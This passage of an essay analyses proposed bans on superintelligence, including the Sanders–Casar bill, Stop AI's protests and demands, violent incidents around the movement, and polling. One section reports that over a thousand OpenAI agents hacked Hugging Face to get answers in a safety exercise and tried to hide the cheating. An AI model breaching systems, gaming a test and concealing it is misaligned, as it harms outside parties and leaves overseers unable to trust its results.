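The ban also covers what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these characteristics, and it counts a company's internal use as deployment.

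Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' existing AI. The sponsors' own words support the objection, since they said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Banning AI that can deceive would cover even more models, because chatbots have been able to lie convincingly for years. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical uses. He may expect companies to remove the forbidden traits, because the bill assigns a new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But nobody knows how to remove the capacity to deceive from a model that can write fiction or play poker. Taken literally, the permanent ban covers much of what Stop AI wants to destroy.

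The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as Stop AI's upper cap. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. A president could prolong the pause indefinitely by not staffing the department, or end it quickly with weak rules.

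Individuals who violated the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, describes as forced dissolution and loss of their charters. The sponsors' summary covers any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, not just executives. That could include an engineer or, because the bill also forbids funding, an investor.

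The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Reason counts as another defect. I think there is a good case for including recklessness, because if developers learn what a model can do only after training it, a law that required advance knowledge would almost never apply. A recklessness standard would cover a company that knew a forbidden ability might well emerge and trained the model anyway. The drawback is that every leading company knows this about its next model, so the standard could cover all of them.

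The bill's phrase "could lead to" is the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it was too unclear which crimes posed a "serious potential risk" of injury in the abstract. The bill's list of six traits gives developers more warning than that law did, but almost any improvement in reasoning or memory could lead to superintelligence. The bill would be safer in court if it applied only to the listed traits and an agency published a test for each.

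The sponsors acted mainly because of the July 2026 breach described at the start of the nonprofits' lawsuit. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to an assignment in a safety exercise. They also tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

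The sponsors' announcements of the bill do not mention Stop AI, and the group is not known to have commented on it. The bill's known supporters include people in the AI industry, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The bill has little chance of passing. Republicans control both chambers, no vote on it had been reported by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. He would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once without defining.

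### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, likens the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but those penalties are harsher. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authorization faces at least 25 years in prison, and up to life. Twenty years is the maximum for a different offence, supporting the weapons program of a foreign terrorist power.

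The atomic weapons law is a good precedent in one respect, because it makes building an atomic weapon a crime even if nobody uses it. Imprisoning people for creating a dangerous object that has hurt nobody would therefore not be new in American law. The law also applies to conduct outside the United States.

But the Act defines an atomic weapon by its principal purpose, and people who build bombs do so deliberately. AI developers are trying to make a product that writes software and answers questions, and the dangerous abilities come with the useful ones. Civilian nuclear power is a closer match for AI because companies may build reactors under licence. Running a reactor without a licence is a crime, but the maximum sentence is much shorter than for building a bomb.

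### How the proposals differ

Perrigo (2026) notes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that several other organizations want to stop superintelligence and that UK lawmakers also have a bill to ban it. These proposals differ more than their slogans suggest.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's surviving proposal | Models at or above GPT-4's level | Permanently | Closure of companies and destruction of models |
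| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; during the pause, work on systems above 10^25 operations | Permanently for superintelligence; until rules exist for the rest | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | 20 years in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path* | Connor Leahy wants to make it a crime |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Training above 10^24 operations | Until countries agree that it is safe to proceed | Mainly action by states against violators |
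| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None stated |
| PauseAI | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Until developers can build them safely and under democratic control | For the treaty's members to decide |

Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who works with the London-based campaign group ControlAI, wants to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence". This is a more explicit call for criminalization than anything in Stop AI's current texts, but its target is much narrower than Stop AI's, and GPT-4 and most of its successors would stay legal.

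The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up AI development but soon turned to its risks. The treaty sets a training limit at a tenth of the bill's figure and would restrict research into better algorithms. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 high-end chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit, so inspectors could safely ignore smaller clusters.

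The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, gathered signatures in 2025 for a statement supporting a prohibition on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. This is the easiest of these proposals to support because it leaves the difficult questions open. People could sign it whether they favored licensing, criminal penalties or a treaty. Its many signatures are therefore good evidence of concern about superintelligence, but little evidence that the signers want anyone sent to prison.

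### Prison, licences or lawsuits

The best argument for criminal penalties is that fines and lawsuits cannot deter a company from risking everyone's lives. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that measure, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A company worth $500 billion could lose at most 1/160,000 of that, even if someone survived to sue it. Prison also punishes the person who made the decision, whereas shareholders pay the fines. A criminal law would give engineers a strong reason to refuse illegal orders and report them.

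A milder alternative is already before Congress. The 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reproduced on congress.wiki, would require advanced AI developers to take part in a federal evaluation program under the Secretary of Energy. A regulator can stop a project by withholding permission, without having to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. This is faster than prosecution and suits cases where nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

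Criminal penalties could also make companies more secretive. Staff who fear prosecution have good reason not to write down a worrying test result, and a lawyer would tell them not to discuss it. For decades, US aviation regulators have usually let pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, because the regulators would rather know about them. An AI law could offer similar protection to people who report a forbidden capability as soon as they find it.

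Development might also move abroad. Congress can make a law apply to Americans overseas, but it cannot easily prosecute a Chinese company that trains its models in China. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Until one is reached, a national ban would slow the leading companies, which gains time but may let their rivals catch up. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, adds that a ban would give up medical advances and savings for families. That objection applies whatever the penalty, and is stronger against a broad ban than against one on superintelligence alone.

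I think prison makes most sense for people who deliberately evade a clear limit, for example by hiding a large training run from a licensing agency. It makes much less sense for someone whose model turns out to have a vaguely defined trait.

Under civil law, anyone who lost money through the breach of Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for what its agents did, and a court could award damages without deciding whether OpenAI should be building such agents. A criminal case would be harder, because the federal hacking law requires someone to have *intentionally* accessed a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. The nonprofits that sued in November go beyond claiming losses and use the breach as evidence for a court-ordered freeze on the most advanced AI. Even if they win, developing AGI will not become a crime, and an executive would risk jail only by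 defying the court's order.

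## How supporters, critics and the public have responded

Stop AI's supporters mostly defend its blockades and say little about its legal demands. David Krueger, an AI researcher, spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference before her trial and called for immediate, nonviolent direct action. He founded Evitable, a safety nonprofit that Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, calls loosely affiliated with the group. According to Gazetteer SF, Krueger said AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and expect the public to accept this without resisting. In his reported remarks, he did not mention prosecuting anyone.

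### The case for breaking the law

Some supporters call Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026), a statement that condemns her imprisonment on human rights grounds. Unlike Kaufmyn, Parks broke the very rule she objected to. Parks's arrest also mattered because tens of thousands of Black residents of Montgomery then stayed off the buses for over a year, and the bus company needed their fares. OpenAI doesn't need anything from the people who sit at its door. QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, is closer to the bus boycott.

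Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, has a more developed argument for unpopular protest. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion are mentoring Stop AI. Hallam expects most people to dislike a blockade. But he argues that somebody who says "I agree with them, I just can't stand their methods" has endorsed the cause, and that the few who admire the methods are the recruits a small group needs. In his view, the group keeps growing if the authorities ignore it and wins sympathy if they crack down.

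The San Francisco authorities avoided the dilemma by taking a middle course. Officers only cited the protesters, and Kaufmyn received her 14-day sentence more than a year later. The sentence brought her press coverage abroad, but it was hardly a crackdown. There is also little sign that Stop AI has grown. It had about 19 full-time and part-time members in early 2025, and about 20 people came to the press conference in 2026.

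Ellen cites Just Stop Oil as proof that civil disobedience works. The group demanded that Britain stop licensing new oil and gas fields, and the Labour government elected in 2024 adopted that policy. But Labour had already promised it in 2023, under pressure from many other campaigners, so it is hard to say how much the group's road blockades contributed.

### Objections from people who share the fear

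Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who also think AI could kill everyone. When Ellen published *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one forum reader praised the protesters but asked him to drop the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely, saying that even natural allies in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it.

Another reader attacked the number itself. Ellen's argument needs small risks to keep accumulating, but a society could divide power among many AI systems so that the rest could restrain any that went wrong. Suppose there are ten independent systems, each with a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and disaster strikes only if at least six fail together. There are 210 ways to pick six systems out of ten, so the yearly risk is about

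210 × 0.01^6 ≈ 2 × 10^-10,

or one in five billion. Ellen replied that a democracy works because its members are humans with similar needs, and that a population of machines would lack this. His reply has some force, because the calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". If one failure in a hundred has a cause that all ten systems share, the yearly risk jumps to about one in 10,000. That adds up to nearly 10% over a thousand years. It's a frightening figure, but a long way from 99%.

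Ellen also gave no date for his 99% estimate, a fact that Stop AI's slogan "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" obscured. In late 2025 he publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

PauseAI's objection is about tactics. Holly Elmore, who expelled Stop AI's founders, told Goldman that she wants "democratic change through democratic means". Reichstadter answers that he isn't trying to reach everybody, only to find enough people who are willing to push back. That approach is sensible for recruiting people to a blockade but less suited to winning a law, which everything in Stop AI's proposal requires. Elmore was on her way to meetings with members of Congress when she gave her first interviews about the attack on Altman's home, and a group with a record of chaining doors would find such meetings harder to get.

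In December 2025 Politico ran a newsletter headlined "The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate". Stop AI was partly responsible for that description. According to Techdirt, its X account had called Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is himself worried about extinction, a "pro-extinction murderer". The group is not known to have answered Politico directly, but it was already changing its tone. In autumn 2025 it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kaufmyn now describes a broader campaign that also covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. At the group's last public event of 2025, a vigil at City Hall, members prayed for the lives of AI company employees.

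### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

The change of tone seems to have contributed to the group's worst crisis. Morgan writes that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the softer message, stormed out of a planning meeting in November 2025. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. Hall says Kirchner, angry at being refused, hit him several times in the head and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

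Stop AI said Kirchner accepted responsibility the same day and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. The group expelled him and told the police it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. On the morning of November 21, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and his laptop and phone inside, but he was gone.

Callers told the police that day that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". Stop AI says it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI kept its San Francisco staff indoors and advised them to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of its security team told employees there was no indication of "active threat activity". No attack followed. The police later warned that Kirchner might be armed.

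No court has tested these allegations. People who knew Kirchner say he was distressed and preoccupied with the idea that AI would hurt his sister. Kaufmyn said she could see he was depressed and wanted to help him, but he was guarded. At her 2026 press conference, she turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch.

Stop AI handled the emergency responsibly, reporting its co-founder, Kirchner, to the police within days and warning the security teams of the major AI companies. It is harder to judge whether the group should have noticed a problem sooner. Kirchner had said in October 2024 that his criminal record didn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon, but people give that reason for being willing to go to jail as well as for hurting someone.

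### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors allege that he threw the firebomb, then hit the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that officers found him carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives, and he also faced state charges, including arson.

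Moreno-Gama had slight contact with both protest groups. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI says he joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after the group told him yes. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

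The known facts support them. He had much more contact with PauseAI, which obeys the law, than with Stop AI, so there is no sign that Stop AI's blockades drew him in.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating people who campaign for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, objected to how machines were disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened. Sizemore similarly argues that nonviolent organizing gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

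Altman wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to de-escalate their rhetoric and tactics. This is the closest OpenAI's leadership has come to replying to Stop AI. The company is not known to have answered the group's demand that it close.

### Does talk of murder lead to violence?

Weiss-Blatt thinks the groups bear some responsibility for the consequences of their language. She argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. In December 2024 she responded to one man's words by asking on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". Eleven months later OpenAI locked down its offices because of the same man, so her worry should be taken seriously.

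Two cases are too few to show that the rhetoric causes violence, since nobody knows how many people have heard it without turning violent. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so if the claim is dangerous to make, that applies to them too. And people have to be able to discuss whether it is true.

Her case is much stronger against the word "murder". Saying that a company is running an unacceptable risk is a call for regulation, but saying that its staff are attempting to murder everyone describes an emergency in which most legal systems allow people to use force to defend others. Stop AI rejects that conclusion and has said it wishes no harm to the people developing superintelligence. But a listener who takes its accusation literally has to find their own reason not to act on it. A group that wants AI executives to face trial could instead say that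 what they do should be a crime.

### Twelve million people

Stop AI argues on its website, which Morgan quotes, that a nonviolent movement can win quickly if enough people join it. Activists who say this often mean 3.5% of the population, a figure that Extinction Rebellion wrote into its founding principles. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who worked with Maria Stephan to compile data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often, and Chenoweth later noticed that none had failed after getting 3.5% of the population to take part at its peak.

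All these campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A government falls when enough soldiers and officials stop obeying it, and a huge crowd can persuade them to stop. A ban on AGI requires a legislature to pass a law and keep enforcing it, and Stop AI wants other countries to do the same. Chenoweth cautioned in 2020 that the 3.5% figure describes past campaigns and may not apply to movements for reform. Two exceptions to it were known by then, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Most successful campaigns never got near 3.5%, and those that did were probably popular for reasons that would have helped them anyway.

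In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. Kaufmyn's press conference drew about 20 people, and organizers of the October 2025 "No Kings" protests against President Trump counted about seven million, roughly 2% of the population.

### Who gains from a disruptive protest

A small group could still matter if it made more moderate groups look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, which was radical in only some versions. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda did not have the same effect. If this carries over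 to AI, Stop AI's use of chains in protests may help PauseAI, but its demand to destroy every model at GPT-4's level won't.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar effect outside the laboratory when they surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The study had no control group, however, so the rise may have had other causes, such as the UN climate summit held that month.

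Disruptive protests usually reduce support for the group behind them. In six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, people were less supportive of movements that blocked highways or vandalized property, and in five of the six they also became less supportive of the cause.

Moderates benefit only if the public knows both groups and can tell them apart. Just Stop Oil was a household name in Britain. Few Americans have heard of Stop AI, and those who have could easily confuse it with PauseAI. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore complained that people had smeared her group by association, which is the opposite of a contrast effect.

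### What the polls asked

Polls suggest that the public is closer to Stop AI's views than the turnout at its protests implies. The group cites a September 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of American voters thought regulation should aim to prevent superintelligent AI. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% favored outlawing AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of the 2,000 American adults it surveyed in autumn 2025 thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

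All three sponsors campaign for strict limits on AI, which is a reason for some caution about the wording. The 64% also includes supporters of both permanent and conditional bans, so it doesn't show how many people agree with Stop AI that AGI can never be proven safe. No known published poll has measured support for imprisoning people who build AGI.

People can also favor a ban without caring much about it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. This would explain why hardly anyone comes to Stop AI's protests even though a majority agrees with its main aim.

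### The larger protests of 2026

Other organizers have drawn bigger crowds with milder demands. In March 2026 a coalition called Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike in London the year before, helped organize the march and called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, according to Futurism. Stop AI and Reichstadter both took part, but the marchers asked for a pause. On July 11 hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Photographs in Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) show banners reading "Stop the AI Race", "Pause AI" and "AI is not inevitable".

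Some protests had little to do with extinction. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes one outside OpenAI over the military use of AI, where people chanted "Quit your job!" at employees. In August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, and the police arrested 13 of them. The occupation was larger than Stop AI's civil disobedience in February 2025. But *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that QuitGPT and the climate group Sunrise Movement organized it, and that the students talked about jobs, drinking water and political donations.

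Participants in the nationwide walkout on October 20 demanded an AI freeze so that Congress could write rules. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded its organizer, Irreplaceable, that summer. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI and reported rallies in 50 cities and college campuses. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part, one ten-thousandth of Chenoweth's threshold.

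None of these protests is reported to have called for a permanent ban on AGI or for criminal charges against executives. Stop AI's founders have had more influence through their methods than through these demands. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic, the company Reichstadter had chosen the year before. Callender's sign told the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea". The initials, RSI, are apparently a pun on recursive self-improvement, which Casar's proposed "skinny bill" targets.
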